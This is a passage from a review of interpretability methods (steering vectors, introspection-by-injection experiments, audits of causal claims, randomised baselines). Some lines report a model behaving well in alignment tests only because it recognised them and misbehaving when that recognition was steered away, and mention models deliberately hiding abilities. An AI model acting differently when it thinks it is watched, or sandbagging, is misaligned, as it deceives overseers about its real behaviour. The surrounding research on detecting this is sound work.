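These reasoning models could backtrack before anyone steered them. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated how much of that ability existed before reasoning training. They compared the distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B with the base model it came from, giving both models the same reasoning text written by the distilled model. To get a vector for each model, they averaged its layer-10 activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking, then subtracted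 its overall average activation. The two vectors were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.74). Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as often as adding its own vector did. Neither vector had this effect on the base model.

The base model therefore already represents something that triggers backtracking in the distilled model, but the base model doesn't respond to it in the same way. This shows that a model can have an input to an ability before it has the ability itself. Nobody knows what the direction represents. It does not directly raise the probability of "wait", and it is active in much of the model's reasoning whether or not the model is about to backtrack. Adding random noise also made the distilled model write "wait" more often, though less than adding the direction did, so part of the effect may be a reaction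 to any disturbance. The study covers only one pair of models.

### One vector and six mathematics benchmarks

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, measured accuracy. They trained their vectors by reinforcement learning instead of computing them from averages. The model attempts each mathematics problem 16 times, and the training adjusts the vectors to make the correct attempts more likely, while the model's own weights stay fixed. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, they trained one vector for each of the 28 layers. These vectors contain about 100,000 numbers in total, compared with the model's more than 7 billion weights.

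The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, none of which was the training set. The software picked tokens at random according to the model's probabilities in every row except the second.

| Version | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| unedited | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| unedited, always taking the most likely token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| one trained vector (layer 14 in Qwen, layer 9 in Llama) | 40.0 | 24.7 |
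| a trained vector in every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| the same training applied to all the weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

In both models, a single vector recovers nearly 90% of the gain from training all the weights. But always taking the most likely token, without any training, recovers 36% of that gain in Qwen and 67% in Llama (second row). So training works partly by making the model more likely to choose the token it already ranked first.

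A vector in Qwen's last layer raises the score to 29.4. It has no later layers to influence, so it can only change the logits directly, and it mainly makes the answer more likely to begin with the word "To". When Sinii and colleagues left the activations alone and put "To" at the end of each prompt, the score rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. This happened whether the software sampled tokens or took the most likely one. With the most likely token, the unedited model would score about 35, roughly 70% of the way from 14.3 to the fully trained model's 43.8.

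The original weights solve many more problems with a better prompt and method of picking tokens. This is the study's best evidence that the ability was already present, and it does not depend on steering. The conditional analysis of abilities treats both as background conditions, so the original model could already solve these problems. The remaining nine points or so are harder to interpret. The vector in the second-to-last layer favours words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may make the model less likely to stop early, but Sinii and colleagues could not work out how the stronger vectors in the middle layers help.

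Vectors trained on one model sometimes improved a related model too. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-following version 94% of the gain it got from vectors trained on it directly. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the general instruction-following model of the same size worse.

### When a small edit does support a broad claim

In some cases, the size of an edit is itself evidence that an ability was already there. Suppose that a researcher switches off 5 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and the model's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU rises from 25% to 60%. There are about 9.3 trillion ways to choose five heads, so specifying one of them takes

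$$\log_2 \binom{1024}{5} \approx 43 \text{ bits}$$

where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. MMLU's test set has 14,042 questions with four options each. Writing down the right answers takes two bits per question, or about 28,000 bits. The choice of heads can supply only a tiny fraction of that, so the model must have supplied the rest.

Luck could add a little, but we can calculate how much. Suppose that the model knew nothing, so that after any edit its answers were only guesses. A researcher who tried every one of $N$ edits and kept the best would still score above 25%, because some sets of guesses are luckier than others. With $n$ questions, a score of $p$ is unlikely to occur anywhere among the $N$ edits once

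$$n\left[\,p\log_2\frac{p}{0.25} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{0.75}\,\right] > \log_2 N$$

by a few bits. For 9.3 trillion edits and 14,042 questions, the two sides are equal at just under 28%. To reach 60% by luck, the researcher would need about $2^{5{,}500}$ edits to choose from.

This conclusion holds however the researcher found the heads, even if the search used the test questions. Choosing a layer or a strength as well would add only a few bits of information. The conclusion is broad because MMLU covers dozens of subjects, but it doesn't show where the model stores its knowledge. Disabling the five heads raised the score, so the knowledge is unlikely to be stored in them.

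The word "To" is a real example of an edit too small to supply the ability itself. Qwen's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so choosing one takes about 17 bits, which is too little to contain the solutions to hundreds of mathematics problems. The same reasoning would apply if a small edit restored the performance of a model that was deliberately hiding its ability.

A large gain does not always reveal a hidden skill, however, because the edit may only have repaired the format of the answers. For example, Bair and colleagues found a head in a smaller Llama model that seems to be used for answering by letter. If someone received the model without that head and restored it, the MMLU score would rise by nearly 37 points. They could correctly conclude that the model had known the answers, but the head would have restored a way of giving answers, not the knowledge. "To" may work similarly, by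 making Qwen more likely to finish in a form that the marking program can read. Marking a sample of the unedited model's answers by hand would help to settle this.

The calculation above assumes that all four letters on a multiple-choice test are equally likely to be right. If 40% of the right answers were C, an edit that made the model always answer C would raise the score from 25% to 40%, and specifying one of four letters takes only two bits of information. Researchers can check for such an edit by shuffling the options and counting how often the model picks each letter.

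The argument also fails for trained vectors. A vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 3,584 numbers, which at 16 bits each is about 57,000 bits, twice as many as the MMLU answers need. Training may not be able to use all of that space, but the answers to a small test need very little of it. AIME, a competition that supplied two of the six benchmarks, has 30 problems a year with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so one year's answers take about 300 bits. Researchers therefore need to test trained vectors on problems left out of training, as Sinii and colleagues did. Even then, a vector of this size might carry a short general method that the model lacked.

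Finally, the model may have memorised a benchmark's answers during its original training. A small edit could then make it produce them even if it lacks the ability. Testing the model on new problems also addresses this possibility.

### Suppressed or lost?

If steering a model into a behaviour is weak evidence that it had the ability, suppressing the behaviour is also weak evidence that the ability is gone. Venhoff and colleagues reduced backtracking by subtracting a vector, but the models had not lost the ability, since backtracking returns when the subtraction stops. Suppression is easier to mistake for loss when it comes from training. Boglioni and colleagues showed that attackers could often recover stored facts from models that had apparently unlearned them.

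In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had a suppressed ability to report that someone had tampered with its activations. While the model processed the first turn of a conversation, they added a vector for a concept such as "love" to its middle layers. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The probability of "yes" was 0.3%, hardly more than the 0.2% without an injection, so by this measure the model could not detect the injection.

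But when the researchers applied the model's final matrix to the activations of earlier layers, a strong "yes" appeared around layers 58 to 62, then faded in the last two or three of the model's 64 layers. They also added a document that explained how a model might access its earlier activations. The probability of "yes" then rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. The document did not say which conversations contained an injection, so the model could not have got the answers from it.

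A prompt that reveals an ability in one model may hide it in another. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. One small change that restores a behaviour is enough to show that the ability survived, but a failed attempt may only mean that the researchers tried the wrong prompt or edit. A claim that an ability is gone therefore needs support from many different failed attempts to recover it.

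### Injecting a thought

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues extended an experiment from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can report on their own internal states. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey took the activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations on the same prompt with other words in place of "bread".

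Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought before mentioning the injected concept, and then named the concept correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never reported detecting an injected thought.

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: what the model reports about its state is true.
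- Grounding: the report depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- Internality: the state influences the report without passing through the model's own output. A model that has just written three sentences about bread could work out from them that it is preoccupied with bread.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers internally that it is in the state, and does not simply turn the state into words.

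The last criterion is the hardest to test. If a researcher makes a model more likely to say "love" and asks what it is thinking about, the model may answer "I am thinking about love". The report is true and depends on the change, but the model may only have started a natural sentence and finished it with the word that had been made more likely. Lindsey therefore asks a yes-or-no question, since making a model more likely to say "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". He presents the results as indirect evidence that the criterion is met and acknowledges that he has not demonstrated this directly.

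He also ruled out the possibility that the injections made the model say "yes" to everything. When he injected the same vectors before unrelated questions whose answer was "no", the model did not say "yes" more often. Random vectors had much less effect than concept vectors. Even when he injected them at four times the usual strength, the model succeeded in only 9 of 100 trials.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's reply, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before the reply, Claude more often said the word was intentional. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have a similar effect. This suggests that Claude checks what it said against its earlier activations. The effect was strongest at a different layer from the detection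 of injected thoughts, so the two probably depend on different mechanisms.

### Reporting a state without consulting it

*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes a general problem with such experiments. The intervention is supposed to change a state that then causes the report, but it might cause the report directly, which Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing. For example, a vector for bread may make the model say that it is thinking about bread only because the vector makes it talk about bread. They think this undermines the evidence from a model naming the injected concept much more than the evidence from it noticing an injection, because a vector for bread has nothing to do with the idea of being injected.

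A comment on Morris and Plunkett's post suggests how bypassing could affect noticing too. Suppose a playwright has bet that she can work the word "aardvark" into her play. In one scene, a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether he feels anything. She has the patient say "yes" so that he can then say he sees an aardvark. Similarly, a model steered towards talking about bread might say "yes" only because that lets it mention bread next. Morris and Plunkett added a note to their post accepting that noticing might have the same problem.

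Lindsey tested this idea by telling the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It could then mention bread after either answer, but its detection rate was 18%, about the same as before. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested two open models with several prompts, one of which rewarded the model for detecting an injection but penalised it for mentioning any concept. With that prompt, the models still detected some injections and made no false reports. An urge to mention the concept is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

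### Noticing something without knowing what

In their replication, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured how often models detected an injected concept and how often they named it correctly. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 and a 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. At the best layers, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, counting only coherent answers. Neither model reported detecting anything in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials, and Llama in at most 12.9%.

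The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Even with "apple" excluded, the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts that Lederman and Mahowald had injected. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's answer, while correct ones came after about 43 words for injections at layer 35. When the researchers stopped the injection before the answer began, Qwen detected it about as often, but it mentioned the concept much less often for injections in later layers.

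The simplest explanation is that the model detects something unusual and then guesses what it is. It guesses correctly mainly when the continuing injection pushes it to talk about the concept. *Introspection or entropy?* reports a similar failure in open models. When asked whether a particular concept had been injected, they answered "yes" about as often for the wrong concept as for the right one.

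Some information about the concept survives after an injection stops. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the vector and then asked their Qwen model to choose the injected concept from a list of nine. With the best prompt, they could read the right choice from the activations of a late layer almost every time for "programming" and in 89% of cases for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can have lasting effects on a model's choices without the model recognising it. Similarly, a person can be more likely to pick a word they heard recently, even if they don't remember hearing it.

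The controls in the replication are less reassuring than Lindsey's. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where these two rates differed clearly, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time it said "yes" to a question about someone injecting thoughts into a cow. Detection rates at that layer were higher than both figures, so a tendency to say "yes" to strange questions doesn't explain all of the detections, but it accounts for part of the headline rates.

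### An unusual prompt or an unusual state?

A model that notices something unusual may not be able to tell whether an injection caused it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had distinguished injections from ordinary trials fairly well, but they often classified these prompts as injections. Even with a third option for manipulation through the text, the models could not distinguish it from injection. Llama mostly chose "injection" and Qwen mostly chose "nothing happened".

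Singh and colleagues also examined earlier studies in which models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. The task seemed to require access to those activations, but simple classifiers that saw only the input token vectors did as well as the models or better. When they used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, a model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. The models had probably learned to classify the text. Injection experiments avoid this problem because the text is the same with and without the injection.

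### How the models produce the report

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google, detects an injected concept. They used transcoders, which are trained separately to approximate the model's MLPs and break their computation into features. Some features in late layers, called gates, make the model more likely to answer "no" and are most active when nothing is unusual. Features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, respond to injections along particular directions and reduce the gates' activity. When the researchers injected a concept but returned the 200 strongest gates to their normal values, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from an injected run into a normal one made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials.

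The features that most directly promote "yes" had no such effect. Macar and colleagues also took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors in each direction. The model detected the injection in both directions for 23.3% of pairs. If a vector is detected because it pushes the model towards "yes", reversing it should push the model away from "yes", so a single "yes" direction cannot explain detection in both directions.

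The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, a model whose developers publish the intermediate stages of its training, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The ability to distinguish trials with an injection from those without one therefore seems to come from later training, even though nobody trained these models to detect injections.

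Later training also hides some of the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. They explain this by proposing that models learn to deny having thoughts, partly through the same direction. The effect of removing it is good evidence of a suppressed ability because the direction comes from requests unrelated to injections. A vector they trained for this task raised detection by about 75 points on new concepts, without false reports. This is weaker evidence that the ability was already there, because the training taught the model how to respond to an injection.

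*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a tendency to say "yes" does not help. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must give that token's label or answer "none", and only its first token counts, so it cannot use its own output as a clue. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing. Injecting random vectors of the same size brought accuracy below chance. When the researchers put the concept's name at one position instead of injecting it, the models rarely chose that position.

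The models were less reliable when there was no injection. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" only 13.3% of the time. The main scores also come from the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so they would probably be lower for an ordinary sample of concepts.

Zou and colleagues found 32 attention heads in each model's middle layers that influence whether the model reports a position, and one or two later heads that influence which position it reports. When they combined the middle-layer heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the later heads' outputs from an injection at another, the model usually reported the second position. Macar and colleagues had found no individual head that mattered much in Gemma. The two results are compatible, because the tasks differ and a group of heads can matter even when no single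 head does.

### Which kind of introspection?

Singh and colleagues use "introspection" in the strong sense only when a model represents something about its own representations. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports could be accurate and caused by the alteration, but producing them would not involve examining thoughts. The circuit in Gemma is more complicated, since it responds to many directions and depends on context, but it could still work by detecting irregularities and blocking a default "no", without representing any state as the model's own.

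Zou and colleagues think detecting an anomaly can count as introspection. They require the model's report to depend on the internal change without relying on the model's output, and to be more than a direct translation of the change into words. This is a reasonable use of the term, and their task provides good evidence of introspection in this sense, so the disagreement is largely about what the word should mean.

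By the behavioural test for abilities, if the models' reports were about injections, they should change when a researcher adds an injection but not when a prompt merely makes the model preoccupied with a topic. The reports of the models that Singh and colleagues studied change in both cases, which fits better with an ability to detect that something is unusual, whatever the cause. The position task shows a more specific ability, since the models could often find an injection that left no trace in the text and usually ignored an out-of-place word.

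The evidence therefore supports only a weak form of "introspection", in which some models can sometimes report a disturbance in their activations through an internal route that does not depend on reading their own output. The evidence that they can recognise the content of the disturbance is much weaker. There is even less evidence that they can introspect on ordinary thinking, because an injection puts a model into a state that ordinary text might never produce. For example, a model could detect every injected vector and still give a false account of how it added two numbers.

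## What evidence should be required before a skill is attributed to a mechanism?

Steering results, like those from edits and ablations, often support a narrower claim than the one researchers draw from them. Two groups have tried to measure how often this happens, and others have proposed tests to detect it.

### How papers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers about the internals of models, published between 2021 and 2026. For each claim, they recorded the strongest kind of causal question that the method could answer (association, intervention or counterfactual), the kind that the wording implied, and the gap between the two. A probe shows only that information is present in the activations, so when a paper used a probe to claim that the model "encodes" grammar, the gap was two levels. When a paper used patching to claim that it had found "the circuit",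 the gap was one level, because "the" suggests that there is no other circuit.

There was a gap in 53.5% of claims (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). Most gaps were of one level. Papers on circuits had the highest rate, 64% on average, and applied work had the lowest, 35%. The rate was the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the gaps.

These figures depend heavily on how one reads ordinary scientific English. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, coded the claims with human oversight, and when it coded them again from a fixed prompt, the rate fell to 41.9%. Seven language models agreed only moderately on how strong the claims were, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), below the researchers' target of 0.6. If we ignore gaps that come only from "the" or from a conventional verb, the rate is 47%. The paper is also inconsistent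 about "encodes", one of the main verbs, which counts as a sign of a counterfactual claim in the audit, while the paper's checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association.

A gap does not necessarily mean that a paper's findings are wrong. Several groups had replicated the results of one strongly worded paper in the sample, and Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to treat the rate as evidence that the field's findings are unreliable. The rate is better evidence that readers cannot judge an experiment's strength from the verbs in its abstract.

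An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a causal claim to follow from the data. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch does not switch on a normally inactive pathway. The patch through an unused neuron, described earlier, violates this assumption. Economists routinely list such assumptions when they make causal claims. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) reports that two coders found no section dedicated to them in any of 30 interpretability papers. Between 19 and 26 of the papers, depending on how one settles the coders' disagreements, used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it.

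The zero is less informative than it looks because the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract rarely reveals whether a paper has a section on assumptions. Lin and Liu's smaller audit did cover main texts, but it used a single coder and ten papers. None of the ten had a dedicated section, though six discussed their assumptions in part. In the larger audit, the coders agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 means agreement no better than chance). Neither sample was random. The audits show that the field has no custom of listing assumptions in one place, but not how many papers ignore their assumptions.

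### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu propose a rule with five parts:

- The abstract states whether the paper makes a causal claim.
- If it does, the abstract names the strategy that supports the claim.
- The main text lists the assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each.
- For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the results change if it fails, or state what finding would count against it.
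- The authors discuss what would remain of their conclusions if the key assumptions were false.

They apply the rule to the original study of name completion in GPT-2 Small, which would have had to state that its circuit contains every pathway that matters, that patching activates no others, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Reviewers could then have asked about parallel pathways a year before Makelov and colleagues raised the problem. Another example is research on sparse autoencoders, where many papers treated the features as a model's basic units until a later study found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

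Such lists could become boilerplate. Lin and Liu answer that reviewers should distinguish real tests from perfunctory ones. The fourth requirement therefore matters most, because testing an assumption, unlike merely stating it, might show that it is false. The checklist by Joshi and colleagues usefully adds that authors should name the alternative explanations they have not ruled out and state where the result applies, for example "GPT-2 Small, English subject–verb agreement".

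### Comparing a result with randomised networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions that seemed to respond to emotion. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for language models. The researcher applies the same method to copies of the network with random weights, which cannot contain a learned mechanism, and counts how often it does as well. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained network and $T_b$ the score on the $b$-th of $B$ randomised networks, the p-value is

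$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 99 randomised networks, $p = 1/100 = 0.01$ if none of them matches the trained network's score, and $p = 5/100 = 0.05$ if four do. The formula adds 1 to both the number of matches and the number of randomised networks because it counts the trained network among those compared. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it would come first one time in a hundred.

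Comparing a trained network with randomised ones can completely change how we interpret a result. Probes on BERT, an early language model from Google, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance at every layer. But the test could not distinguish the trained network from 100 randomised ones at any layer. A random network still passes on information about which words a review contains, and those words reveal a lot about the reviewer's opinion. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only the trained network's middle layers did better than the random networks.

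A third probe, which predicted the coordinates of places from their names, partly passed. Pythia-160M's token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through randomised layers lowered the figure to 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and the final trained layers clearly beat the random ones. So the trained layers add some geographical structure, but much of what the probe finds was already in the token vectors.

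Instead of randomising every weight, a researcher can randomise one block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version of the model. Each comparison tests something different. Several need at most one extra run of the model, and 20 comparisons are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the test a low bar, and for claims about skills it can fail to rule anything out. A Llama model with random weights cannot do arithmetic, so removing its heads cannot make its arithmetic worse, and any damage to the trained model would pass the test. A better comparison uses random sets of heads in the trained model, with the same formula. If removing the five chosen heads does more damage than removing any of 99 random sets from the same layers, $p$ is again 0.01. The problems used for this test must be different from those used to choose the heads,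 because a search favours heads whose removal happened to do the most damage on the problems it used.

A small p-value also doesn't show which of several equally well-fitting explanations is correct. Take the OR gate described earlier, where the model answers "yes" if either A or B is active. A circuit that keeps only A gives the right answers, and so does a circuit that keeps only B. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. But setting A to 1 on a "no" prompt makes the full model answer "yes", while the circuit that keeps only B still answers "no". The same test with B rules out the circuit that keeps only A, which leaves the circuit with both. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, so the recommendation is to report every explanation the tests don't rule out.

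### Deciding in advance what would defeat a claim

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asks whether a model uses the information that produced its answer when it explains that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made the three main models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. When explaining its answer, the model might be ignoring the expert's opinion or using it without mentioning it.

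Eftekharizadeh pairs each kind of internal evidence with an innocent explanation and a control that would expose it:

| Evidence that the explanation uses the expert's opinion | What else could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | They matter for any fluent text | Other components with the same layer, type and general importance |
| Copying activations from the answer into the explanation changes the explanation | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run where the expert chose a different option |
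| A direction predicts which option the expert chose | The information is present but unused | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels |

The second control showed that almost all of the effect came from inserting activations, regardless of which expert opinion the run contained. Activations from the original run changed the explanation's next-token probabilities by 0.194, and activations from a run with a different expert opinion changed them by 0.189.

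For the third kind of evidence, Eftekharizadeh fixed a numerical rule before looking at the test data. If $\theta$ is the effect of editing along the fitted direction and $\theta_0$ the effect of editing along a control direction, the ratio

$$R = \frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|}$$

is the share of the effect that a direction with no information about the expert can reproduce. To pass, the fitted direction's effect had to differ reliably from zero, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for $R$ had to be below 0.5. The control's own effect also had to stay within 10% of the effect of really changing the expert's opinion. To avoid favouring a layer where the edit happened to work, Eftekharizadeh chose the layer by how well the direction predicted the expert's choice.

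None of the three main models passed. In Llama 3.2 3B, the most instructive failure, the direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect of the direction fitted to the real labels, so most of that effect came from the fitting procedure. The usual standard would have counted this result as a success, because the direction fitted to the real labels predicted the expert's choice almost perfectly and had a clearly larger effect than a random direction matched to the model's usual activations.

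Eftekharizadeh later tested a smaller Llama model, which passed on one of two kinds of edit. However, the edits along the fitted direction were about 3 and 12 times as large as those along the two controls, which might explain their stronger effect. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass and the imbalance together without changing the rule. In the same model, another effect looked reliable on the data used to design the experiment but vanished on the test data, which is the kind of failure a rule fixed in advance is meant to catch.

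The study shows more about standards of evidence than about explanations. The largest effect was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's opinion, and the threshold of 0.5 is a matter of judgment. Eftekharizadeh cautiously interprets a failed test as meaning that the claim is "not established" for the site and edit tested, because the information might travel by another route.

### Comparing the methods themselves

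Besides checking individual claims, researchers can test how well their methods find mechanisms. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for this purpose, fixes the tasks, prompts and scoring so that different methods can be compared on equal terms. The tasks are name completion, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions.

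One part of the benchmark tests methods that find circuits. Each method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's edges to all of them. One of the two scores is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

where $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the edges. Zero is perfect. On arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, random circuits scored 0.75 and the best methods scored 0.00 after rounding. On the harder science questions, the best score was 0.18, compared with 0.74 for random circuits.

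These are large improvements on chance, but a method can score near zero without finding a small mechanism. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges make up only 1% of the range of sizes, so a method whose circuits recovered nothing up to that size and everything beyond it would still score about 0.01. A score near zero shows that a method ranks components well over a wide range of sizes, which is weaker than showing that a few heads are enough.

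Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit. The best method ranked the model's edges with an AUROC of 0.81. Measuring each edge's effect exactly and individually gave only 0.28, which is worse than guessing. They suggest that this slow method had too few examples, or that the effects of single edges poorly predict what happens when many edges change together.

The other part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a variable from a proposed algorithm. For addition, the variable is the carried 1. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 does not, so copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama 3.1, distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions to patch, produced the predicted answer 65% of the time at the best layer. In Gemma 2, no method exceeded 44%. When the variable was the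 answer to a science question, the best methods reached 99% to 100%. The low scores for carrying give at best weak support to the idea that these models add the way children learn to at school. They fit better with the many overlapping rules that Nikankin and colleagues found. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

Scores have risen since then. According to the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and leaving out components with unstable effects helped to find circuits, and non-linear methods helped to find variables. However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a proof that sufficiently flexible non-linear methods can match a proposed algorithm even to a random network, so a better score from a more flexible method may show only that the method can fit more.

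### Is usefulness enough?

All these standards assume the goal is a true account of the mechanism. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) proposes judging research mainly by whether it helps with well-chosen practical tasks that stand in for problems researchers expect to face with future models.

An edit can expose a misleading test result before researchers have a full account of the mechanism, as happened in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never misbehaved in the company's existing alignment tests, but only because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They understood very little about how the model recognised a test, and they derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

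The team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders could reconstruct a model's activations. The team learned little from better scores about what the tool was good for, and more from trying it on practical tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. After results like this, the team gave the research a lower priority.

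In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objects to this way of choosing research. The reader argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be useful for, so researchers who insist on a foreseeable benefit may miss the most important discoveries.

A different objection, from Joshi and colleagues, is that success on a practical task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other explanations of that success under which the real goal would not be met. The classifiers that failed on unfamiliar data had done well on familiar data, where they could succeed without relying on features that would carry over. On this view, researchers with practical aims also need to know which explanations their evidence rules out.

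The two positions differ less than they seem to. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector might catch only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", and recommends testing on different data. It also counts a falsifiable prediction about an intervention as a practical task. The remaining disagreement depends on what someone wants to conclude. To make Claude ignore signs of a test, Anthropic needed only a vector that controls the behaviour. To conclude that the model would misbehave outside tests, it also needed to know that the 8% was not a side effect of the steering. Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty. The vector's usefulness alone doesn't support this conclusion, because the conclusion is about the unedited model.

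*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that both sides should accept. The researchers' system, CHIVE, searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour, such as a coding mistake, then edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. In one case, misleading parameter names seemed to cause a coding error, so renaming them should have prevented it. The researchers gave another AI agent the transcript and one proposed edit, and asked it for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour.

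Some agents could also consult a tool that reads the model's activations, either a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in words. Agents with any of these tools predicted no better than agents that saw only the transcript, across two target models and three families of predicting agent. The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were usually visible in the transcript too, and the tools almost never showed that the feature caused the behaviour.

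Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours were simple, and that anyone who can run the model could find the right answer by trying the edit. The tools may be more useful for detecting a state such as an intention to conceal something, where no such check exists. The study tested tools that only read activations, so it is not evidence against patching or ablation. But it supports treating causal claims from such tools as only suggestive, and its comparison with the transcript is worth copying. A proposed mechanism has added little so far if a careful reader of the prompts could make all the same predictions without it.

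### Minimum tests for the five claims

The tests needed depend on the claim. For each of the five claims from the first section, the table lists the minimum tests required, in addition to those for the claims above it. A result in the last column refutes the claim only for the chosen site, prompts and replacement values.

| Claim | Minimum tests | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The edit changed the output on these prompts | Run the same prompts with and without the edit, and measure how much results vary by chance | The difference is no larger than chance variation |
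| The site can control the behaviour | Make different changes at the site and predict a different output for each on new prompts; repeat with random and scrambled-label edits of the same size | The outputs do not follow the predictions, or the control edits work equally well |
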